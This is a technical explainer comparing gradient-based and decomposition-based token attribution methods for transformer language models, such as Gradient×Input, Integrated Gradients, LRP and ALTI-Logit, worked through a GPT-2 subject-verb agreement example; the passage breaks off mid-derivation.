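# Decomposition-based and gradient-based attribution in language models: what each measures and where they disagree

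## Token scores and the parts of a language model they depend on

Token attribution explains one chosen output of a language model, usually the next word, by giving each input token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for its importance to that output. Gradient-based methods measure how the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. Decomposition-based methods divide the output value among the tokens. The two approaches often rank the same tokens differently.

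GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI (2019), has to continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" or "have". The correct form is "has", because the verb agrees with "report" and not with the nearer plural noun, "Impressionists". In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) scored the tokens for this choice in several ways. ALTI-Logit, their proposed decomposition method, pointed to "report". Two gradient scores and erasure, which removes a token and records the change in the output, did not, and these three also disagreed with one another.

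Grammar determines which word should decide the verb, but the model may have used a different one. The article "A" is also singular, so a model could in principle get the verb right from the article alone. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two groups of test sentences because of a similar ambiguity. In "Many people have", both the quantifier and the noun indicate the number. A ranking that places "report" low may therefore be a poor ranking, or it may accurately describe a model that relies on something else. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the model gets from the words to the verb.

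### From tokens to a logit

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary; a rare word such as "Impressionists" may be split into several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers, in a learned table with one row per token. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 Small has 50,257 possible tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers, while Meta's Llama-3.2-1B has 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 2,048 numbers. Token scores refer back to these vectors because their numbers can be changed by small amounts, which is impossible for a discrete symbol such as the token "report".

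From here on every position in the text has a vector of its own, which the layers update by addition. Later papers credit this view of the model to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Layer $l$ adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

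$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a recent model with 1.6 billion parameters that uses the same two additions. However, some experimental designs, including *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), replace the single stream with several.

Only the attention block moves information between positions. The model reads its prediction off the last position, whose stream begins as the embedding of the last piece of "Impressionists", so whatever "report" contributes has to arrive there through attention. The block consists of several heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key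 at position $j$ gives a matching score. A softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of a query or key, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

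Raising one token's matching score lowers the weights of the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the first two tokens lose weight although their own scores have not changed. "Report" can thus affect the verb both through its value, which is added to the sum, and through its key, which changes the weight of every other token. It also has an indirect effect once later positions have taken in information from it, because their queries then depend on it too. Newer models often let several query heads share one key and value head, which saves memory without changing the formula. In *OPEN-1B*, sixteen query heads share four key and value heads.

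Before each block, current models normalise the stream; early transformers did so after the block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

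$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\text{RMS}(z)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k z_k^2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling $z$ also doubles its root mean square, so the output stays the same. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the gain. The division keeps the vector's direction but not its length. Because the divisor depends on all the entries, changing the size of one rescales all the others.

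The MLP works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 it multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative numbers to zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother version defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. GELU maps 3 to almost 3, 1 to 0.84 and −1 to −0.16.

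Most recent models have a multiplicative gate in this place. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such gates and found lower prediction error than with ReLU or GELU at equal size, for which he offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". His SwiGLU variant has since spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. In the notation of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), it reads

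$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big], \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both factors depend on the same vector $x$, so the block multiplies one function of its input by another. Attention does the same, since the weights $a_{ij}$ and the values $v_j$ are both computed from the residual stream.

After the last layer, a final normalisation and an "unembedding" matrix $U$ convert the stream at the last position into one number for each token of the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a softmax over them gives the probabilities of the next token. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the normalised final vector with the column $U_w$. With the final normalisation factor held at its computed value, and its gain folded into $U_w$, the logit is a plain sum, apart from bias terms:

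$$\text{logit}_w = x_n \cdot U_w + \sum_{l} \text{Attn}^l_n \cdot U_w + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^l_n \cdot U_w$$

For GPT-2 Small the sum has 25 terms: the last token's embedding and the outputs of twelve attention blocks and twelve MLPs. Dividing the sum by component therefore takes almost no extra work, but dividing it by token is harder. Only the embedding belongs to a single token, which is the end of "Impressionists". The share of "report" is somewhere in the other 24 terms, mixed with the shares of its neighbours.

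### Choosing the number to explain

The target logit is the logit of the word whose prediction needs explaining. It is often an awkward choice for language models because many factors affect the prediction of a single word. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Scores for "barking" alone tend to single out "from", which explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why that verb is "barking".

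Their remedy is a contrastive target, the logit of the predicted word minus that of a chosen alternative, the foil. With "crying" as the foil, the explanation moves to "dog", since dogs typically bark. With "walking" as the foil, it moves to "stop", since people more often want barking to stop than walking. Only the foil differs between the two cases, so a contrastive score is incomplete without it.

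For the running example the target is

$$y = \text{logit}_{\text{has}} - \text{logit}_{\text{have}} = \log\frac{P(\text{has})}{P(\text{have})}$$

The second equality holds because the softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels. If $y$ is 3, the model gives "has" about twenty times the probability of "have". The subtraction also removes anything the two logits have in common. If the word "about" raised the logits of all verbs by the same amount, it would get a positive score for the logit of "has" but a score of zero for the difference. Arras and colleagues use this kind of target, correct verb form minus opposite form, in their subject-verb agreement benchmark.

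### The gradient, and one score per token

The gradient of $y$ with respect to the embedding of "report" is a list of 768 rates, one for each number in the embedding. Each rate is how fast $y$ rises or falls as that number increases and the rest of the input stays fixed. For a small enough change $\Delta x_i$ in the embedding, $y$ changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and $\Delta x_i$. The approximation can fail for larger changes because the rates change as the embedding changes.

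Nobody has to measure the rates one by one. If an input number $x$ affects $y$ only by way of some intermediate numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}$$

The chain rule multiplies the rates along each route from $x$ to $y$, then adds the products. If $x$ raises $z_1$ at rate 2 and lowers $z_2$ at rate 1, while $y$ rises at rate 3 with $z_1$ and at rate 4 with $z_2$, then $y$ responds to $x$ at rate 3·2 − 4·1 = 2. Software applies the rule layer by layer, from the target back to the embeddings, so one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token. In a transformer, the routes include the residual stream, which bypasses each block at rate 1, and all the paths through values, keys, queries, normalisation factors and gates.

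The gradient for "report" has 768 entries, but a reader wants a single score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists two common ways to get one. The first is the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient vector, for instance by adding up the absolute values of its entries. The second is Gradient×Input, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding.

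Two scores computed from the same gradient can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose two tokens both have the two-number embedding (1, 1), and the gradient is (2, −3) for the first token and (1, 1) for the second. The absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 5 and 2, so the first token ranks higher. The dot products of gradient and embedding are −1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher, because the first token's large gradient entries have opposite signs and mostly cancel. The two gradient scores disagreed in this way on the Impressionists sentence.

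Decomposition methods that work at the level of single numbers, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, require fewer choices here. They give each of the 768 numbers a signed share of the target, and the token's score is the sum of its shares. The scores for the pieces of a split word like "Impressionists" can be added in the same way. Arras and colleagues note that among gradient norms, the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares can also be added across pieces. Euclidean lengths can't, because two pieces with gradients of length 3 and 4 have a joint gradient of length 5 rather than 7.

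For a contrastive target, Gradient×Input gives the same result whether one subtracts the logits first or the token scores afterwards, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The order does matter for the gradient norm. Suppose the gradients of the "has" and "have" logits with respect to "report" are equally large. If they are identical, the contrastive gradient norm is zero, but if they point in opposite directions, it is twice as large as either separate norm. Subtracting the two separate norms would give zero in both cases. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the logits first.

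### Two questions about one number

A gradient score measures how much the gap between "has" and "have" would change if the embedding of "report" shifted a little. A decomposition score measures how much of the gap's actual size, say 3, belongs to "report". Arras and colleagues write that gradient methods explain the derivatives of the logit and not the logit itself. In the decomposition literature, a token's portion of the target is called its relevance, and the requirement that the portions add up to the target is called conservation.

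The questions can have different answers even for a function as simple as $y = 3a + b$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the value is 8. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.3, while raising $b$ by 0.1 adds only 0.1, so a small adjustment to $a$ has more effect. But $b$ contributes 5 of the 8, and $a$ contributes only 3.

Both rankings in this example are uncontroversial because the function is a sum and each term contains one input. The gap between "has" and "have" is not a sum of this kind, because an attention head multiplies a weight by a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. The rates of change are still well defined, at 4 for the weight and 0.5 for the value. But dividing the 2 between the weight and the value requires an additional rule, and decomposition methods use different rules.

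## What gradient scores measure

Rates of change need no such rule, because each entry of the gradient has exactly one value for a given model, input and target. Any other network that computes the same function has the same gradient. The analyst has to make a choice only afterwards, when combining the 768 rates for "report" into a single score.

### The size of the gradient

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the target $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$, with entries $g_{ik}$. Arras and colleagues use two versions of the gradient norm:

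$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{ik}|, \qquad \|g_i\|_2^2 = \sum_k g_{ik}^2$$

If each number in the embedding may move by at most a small amount $\delta$, the largest possible change in $y$ is about $\delta\,\|g_i\|_1$. If the embedding as a whole may move a distance $\delta$ in any direction, the largest possible change is about $\delta$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. (Squaring that length changes the values but not the order of the tokens.) The gradient norm therefore measures the largest effect that a small change to a token's embedding could have on $y$, whether or not the change is in the direction of a real word.

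The two versions can rank tokens differently. A token with gradient (3, 0) scores 3 on the first and 9 on the second, while a token with gradient (2, 2) scores 4 and 8. Arras and colleagues tried both in their benchmark and reported only the better one.

Language researchers adopted the gradient norm from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel by the largest absolute derivative of the class score among its colour channels. They described the result as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most.

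Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the same idea to word embeddings in sentiment classifiers. They gave a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The absolute gradients were large only in the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so the first clause must have decided the outcome despite its low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate individual contributions and may not suffice in highly nonlinear cases. The scores could still be correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change to "hate" may have had little effect on a classification that was already firm.

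A norm also has no sign, so a word that favours "has" and a word that favours "have" get the same score if their gradients are equally large. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left absolute gradients out of their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Gradient×Input and its zero reference

Gradient×Input keeps the sign. It comes from the first-order Taylor approximation, the straight-line estimate that a change $\Delta$ in one embedding changes $y$ by about $g_i \cdot \Delta$. Moving the embedding to zero means $\Delta = -x_i$, so

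$$y(x_i) - y(0) \approx g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}$$

The right-hand side is Gradient×Input. It estimates how much the target would fall if the token's embedding were zero, an interpretation that *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also gives. Multiplying by $x_i$ implies this comparison with zero, so no baseline has to be chosen separately. The estimate is exact if $y$ changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks to zero. But shrinking it to zero is a large step, equal to the embedding's full length, so the estimate can be far off.

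The score $g_i \cdot x_i$ also has an interpretation that doesn't involve such extrapolation. If we multiply the embedding $x_i$ by a factor $s$, the score is exactly the rate at which $y$ changes with $s$ at $s = 1$. Shrinking the embedding by one per cent lowers $y$ by about one per cent of the score.

If $b$ rises from 5 to 10 in the earlier function $f = 3a + b$, the output is 13. The gradient still ranks $a$ first (3 against 1), but Gradient×Input ranks $b$ first (10 against 3). Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with an investor who puts 100,000 dollars into an investment that returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and 1,000 dollars into one that returns 10. An extra dollar would return far more in the second investment, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. They call scores like the gradient local attribution and scores like Gradient×Input global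 attribution, and they think people usually want global attribution from an explanation. Someone looking for the smallest edit that would make GPT-2 write "have" would want local attribution.

The score of 10 for $b$ depends on comparing it with zero. If $b$ were normally 9, comparing it with 9 would give a score of 1, and $a$ would rank first again. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in images. If black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

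In text, a milder form of this problem is that words with small embeddings tend to get low scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defend the zero reference by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit a zero vector represents a word that does not matter. They concede that an all-zero embedding, unlike a black image, is not a valid network input. Their experience with text came from a question classifier and a translation system built on recurrent networks, so it does not settle whether zero is a good reference for a transformer such as GPT-2.

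The names of these scores vary between papers. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) takes the dot product with the embedding for every gradient method it tests, so its "vanilla gradient" is Gradient×Input, not a gradient norm.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The Taylor estimate fails completely when the function has flattened out before it reaches the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function with a single ReLU unit as their example:

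$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that point. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so the gradient norm and Gradient×Input are both 0, even though setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, meaning that small changes to the input no longer change the output. The sentence with "hate" may be an example, though Li and colleagues did not test for that. Attention weights can also saturate when one token already receives nearly all the weight.

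Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, y\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the path from 0 to 2 has slope 1 in its first half and slope 0 in its second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the IG score is their product, 1, which equals the full output.

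For a sentence, all embeddings move together. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and with a zero baseline, every word is present at half strength. By the chain rule, the rate at which $y$ changes along the path is the sum, over all tokens, of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = y(x) - y(x')$$

IG measures each token's share of the change in the target between the baseline and the input. If the gap between the logits of "has" and "have" is 3 for the real sentence and 0.5 for the baseline, the shares add up to 2.5. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the shares add up to roughly the output for the input.

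Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points in the ReLU example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at two of them and the score is 0.8. With 101 points, the score is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the correct value, $y(x) - y(x')$, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Each point requires another backward pass. If the sum is not close to $y(x) - y(x')$, there are too few points.

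No such check exists for the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the IG score in the example is 0, because the function has the same value at 1.5 and at 2. Both scores are correct, but they measure the function's change from different baselines.

Attribution methods that share a baseline and sum to the correct total can still divide that total differently among the inputs. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero, IG gives the whole output to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

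### Noise in the gradient

Gradients can also vary so much between nearby inputs that a score computed at one input is a poor estimate of the score at others close to it. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for one pixel of a photograph while altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier kept giving the right answer, but the derivatives changed considerably.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) explains how depth can cause this. In plain, untrained ReLU networks, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After 24 layers it is about one part in 17 million, and a plot of the gradient against the input looks like white noise.

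Ferrando and colleagues, in their *Primer*, list shattering among the known problems of gradient scores for language models, but the original analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues supports a weaker claim. They expected shattering to decrease during training, and they found that networks with skip connections, the same kind of addition that forms the residual stream, are far more resistant to it. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and batch normalisation, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1, and of 0.1 without that scaling. Transformers use a different normalisation and contain attention, which the analysis does not cover, so it gives a reason to expect some noise in their gradients but does not estimate how much.

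SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i}\, y(x + \varepsilon_r), \qquad \varepsilon_r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The result measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input, and $\sigma$ sets the size of that neighbourhood. For images, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, and they acknowledged that the noisy original might faithfully describe an erratic function.

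The choice of $\sigma$ can decide the result. In the saturated ReLU example at $x = 2$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives almost 0, because almost no samples fall in the sloping part below 1. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16 per cent of the samples fall there, and the average gradient is 0.16.

Arras and colleagues left both IG and SmoothGrad out of their comparison partly because IG requires choosing a baseline and SmoothGrad a noise level. In ordinary use nobody knows the true explanation, so there is nothing to tune these settings against. This is a serious objection to picking whichever setting gives the most pleasing picture. The objection is weaker when the baseline is part of the question, as the foil is in a contrastive target. Someone who wants to know why the model prefers "has" more strongly in one sentence than in another can use the second sentence as the baseline, provided the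 two have the same number of tokens.

### Small changes and real words

A more basic objection to all of these scores is that the model's response to a tiny change in an embedding may be unrelated to its response to a different word. A writer can replace "report" with "reports", but adding 0.01 to the ninth number in the embedding of "report" produces a vector that matches no word in the model's vocabulary.

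Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) give one reply in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. A network can represent a word as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the actual word's entry is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the word's embedding. The derivative of the output with respect to the entry that is 1 then equals the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is Gradient×Input. The score is therefore a derivative with respect to the word's presence. This gives the small change a clearer meaning, but the change is still not a possible edit, because presence is either 1 or 0 in any real text.

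Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of this derivative, computed for a training loss rather than a logit, to pick the most important sentences in film reviews. A separate classifier then judged the sentiment of the shortened reviews. It was right 82.8 per cent of the time with a fifth of the sentences, compared with 83.0 per cent for full reviews and 73.2 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. The derivatives had evidently found sentences that express the sentiment. It is less certain that the original network relied on those sentences, because a different classifier judged the reviews.

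The gradient can also estimate the effect of a real substitution. Replacing "report" with "reports" changes the embedding by $\Delta = x_{\text{reports}} - x_{\text{report}}$, and by the Taylor formula, $y$ changes by about $g \cdot \Delta$. This estimate is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation over that distance, and only experiments with altered sentences can show how accurate that is for a given model.

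### Why the scores need not add up

For $f = 3a + b$, the output changes by 3 per unit change in $a$ and by 1 per unit change in $b$. These rates are not portions of the output, so people who use gradient norms don't expect their sum, 4, to equal the output of 13.

Gradient×Input scores are in the same units as the output. In some networks, such as those with only ReLU units and no bias terms, they add up to exactly the output, but they generally don't. In the earlier example, an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give an output of 2. The weight's gradient is 4 and the value's gradient is 0.5, so each gets a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the scores add up to 4, twice the output.

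Each score still correctly estimates the effect of removing its factor. Setting either the weight or the value to zero removes the whole output of 2. The two effects overlap because the output depends on both factors being nonzero. IG from a zero baseline gives each factor a score of 1, so the scores sum to the output, but neither score equals the effect of removing that factor alone.

Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. They compared five methods, including Gradient×Input, IG and removing one input at a time. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of the five produces scores that correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, because one number per input can't describe how the inputs act in combination.

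Whether scores need to add up to the correct total therefore depends on their use. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when the output matters as a number. For example, if a model sets insurance premiums, a customer might ask how much of the price is due to each factor. Someone who only wants to know which word in a prompt the verb is most sensitive to doesn't need the scores to add up to anything.

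## What decomposition scores measure

Decomposition methods start from the requirement that the scores add up. If the gap between the logits of "has" and "have" is 3, the method has to divide exactly 3 among the tokens of "A report about the Impressionists" and the model's own bias terms. With $R_i$ for the relevance of token $i$ and $B$ for the total share of the biases, conservation for the whole model is

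$$\sum_i R_i + B = y$$

A positive $R_i$ counts toward "has", and a negative one toward "have". The equation fixes only the total. It would still hold if "A" received the whole 3 and every other token received nothing, so a usable method needs further rules for dividing the total.

### Conservation layer by layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to know which pixels of a photograph count for a class and which count against it. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), applies conservation at every layer of the network:

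$$y = \sum_j R_j^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, where a neuron is a single number that the layer computes. Layer 0 is the input. LRP starts with the target at the top and works backward. Each neuron $j$ passes a portion $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ of its relevance to each of its inputs $i$, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

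Each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and it passes all of that relevance on to its inputs. If we add up $R_i$ over all inputs and swap the order of the two sums, we get the total of $R_j$ over the layer above. Conservation at each neuron therefore guarantees conservation for the whole network. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

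Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample that even this stricter form allows implausible results. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with a bias of 1, so its output is 5. Suppose its relevance is also 5. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the two contributions gives 3.75 and 1.25. These add up to 5, but the second input gets a positive share although it lowered the output. This scheme always gives every input a share with the same sign as the output, which Bach and colleagues considered unrealistic for many classification problems.

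### The ε-rule in a single layer

Their first rule keeps the signs. If $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ is the neuron's total including its bias, the ε-rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ it becomes LRP-0, which shares relevance in proportion to the contributions. For the neuron above, LRP-0 multiplies each contribution by 5/5 and returns 6 and −2 for the inputs and 1 for the bias. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the denominator is 5.5, so the rule multiplies each contribution by 5/5.5 instead. The shares then add up to about 4.55, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.45.

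This loss is accepted because LRP-0 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9 with no bias, the output is only 0.1, and a relevance of 5 is split into shares of 300 and −295. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the shares are 50 and about −49. These are still large, but they stay bounded as the output approaches zero. The stabiliser absorbs more than four fifths of the relevance here because ε is large compared with the output.

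Bach and colleagues also proposed rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. One version uses only the positive contributions, here 6 and the bias of 1. The table compares this version with the other ways of dividing the same relevance of 5.

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing −2 | Bias of 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 5.45 | −1.82 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
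| Positive contributions only | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 5 |
| Absolute size, inputs only | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 |

Three of the four rules conserve relevance exactly, yet they give the second input different scores. Researchers have chosen between them largely from experience. Arras and colleagues use the ε-rule in their comparison of methods for language models because it had worked well on text, while other rules had worked better on image networks.

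An activation function usually follows the weighted sum. LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. If GELU turns a sum of 1 into 0.84 and the 0.84 has a relevance of 2, the sum also has a relevance of 2. This step does not use the function's slope. Bach and colleagues point out that the rule works even for functions with jumps, where a gradient method would have no derivative.

Negative relevance is harder to interpret over several layers because signs can flip twice. Suppose the neuron in the example favours "have", so its relevance for the gap is −5. LRP-0 then gives −6 to the first input and +2 to the second. The second input gets a positive share because it weakened a neuron that favoured the wrong verb. A token's final score is the sum of these shares over every route through the network, so a score near zero can mean that the token was unimportant or that large positive and negative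 shares cancelled.

The target also determines what the sign means. *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) describes how LRP computes a separate set of scores for each class, so the same word can count for one class and against another. With LRP-0, the scores for "has" minus the scores for "have" equal the scores for the gap. This is because each share is the relevance from the layer above multiplied by $z_{ij}/z_j$, which depends only on the forward pass.

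### The share of the biases

A bias contributes to a neuron whatever the text is. In the LSTM chapter, Arras and colleagues represent it as an extra neuron with the constant value 1, whose connection weight is the bias. This neuron gets a share of the score like any other input, but it has no inputs of its own, so its share never reaches a token.

In the example, the inputs receive 6 − 2 = 4 of the neuron's 5 units of relevance. GPT-2 has biases in its attention blocks, MLPs and LayerNorms, so relevance can end up in biases at every layer. If the gap is 3 and the token scores add up to 2.2, the missing 0.8 may have gone to the biases, so the difference is not necessarily an error. The biases' total share can also be negative, and then the token scores add up to more than the gap. Arras and colleagues suggest testing LRP software by setting all biases in the model to zero and checking that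 the token scores add up to the logit.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) defines completeness as requiring the input terms and the bias terms together to equal the output. Bach and colleagues mention spreading the bias share over the inputs instead. An even split in the example gives 6.5 and −1.5, which again add up to 5. The attribution then looks complete, but each input's score includes half a unit that came from the bias.

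### Taylor expansions as a justification

The proportional rule is plausible, but Bach and colleagues did not derive it from a more basic principle. They also considered a more direct method for comparison, a Taylor expansion of the whole classifier around a second image $\tilde{x}$ for which the output is zero:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(\tilde{x})\,(x_d - \tilde{x}_d)$$

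Each term would be one pixel's share. A suitable $\tilde{x}$ is hard to find. Searching close to the original may produce an image that looks the same to a person, in which case the differences explain nothing. Searching along the line toward an image of another class may produce something unlike any natural photograph. LRP needs no second input, which Bach and colleagues present as an advantage.

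Deep Taylor decomposition, a later framework, applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons in the layer below and expands this function around a point where it is zero. The first-order terms are the shares of relevance that the lower-layer neurons receive.

Different zero points lead to different LRP rules. Without its bias, the neuron from the table has an output and relevance of 4. If the zero point has both inputs at zero, the terms are 6 and −2, as in LRP-0. If it instead keeps the second contribution at −2 and lowers the first from 6 to 2, the terms are 4 and 0, as in the rule that uses only positive contributions. LRP avoids choosing a baseline sentence, but on this reading each of its rules implies a reference point at every neuron.

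The framework can also handle products, which the proportional rule does not cover. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which gates, numbers between 0 and 1, multiply signals. Arras and colleagues observe that a gate never reaches exactly zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero. At such a point, changing the gate does not change the product, so the gate's term is zero and the signal receives all the relevance.

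Attention weights are never exactly zero either, so by the same argument, the product of a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 should be credited entirely to the value. CP-LRP, a version of LRP for transformers, follows this rule, but another version, AttnLRP, credits half to each factor.

This is weaker than a proof. The true relevance function of a neuron deep in a network is hard to expand, so Arras and colleagues replace it with a simpler function that has the same value at the current input. They also choose the nearest zero point, which is reasonable, but other choices are possible.

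### ALTI-Logit step by step

ALTI-Logit also assigns scores to tokens, but it works forward through the model with whole vectors, while LRP works backward with single numbers. Ferrando and colleagues start from the sum in the first section, which writes the target as the contributions of the last token's embedding, the attention blocks and the MLPs. For the gap between "has" and "have", they multiply each of these vectors by $U_y = U_{\text{has}} - U_{\text{have}}$.

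The next step splits each attention output at the last position $n$ into one vector per position $j$. Attention weights and the standard deviations in LayerNorm stay at the values from the forward pass, so the output is a plain sum:

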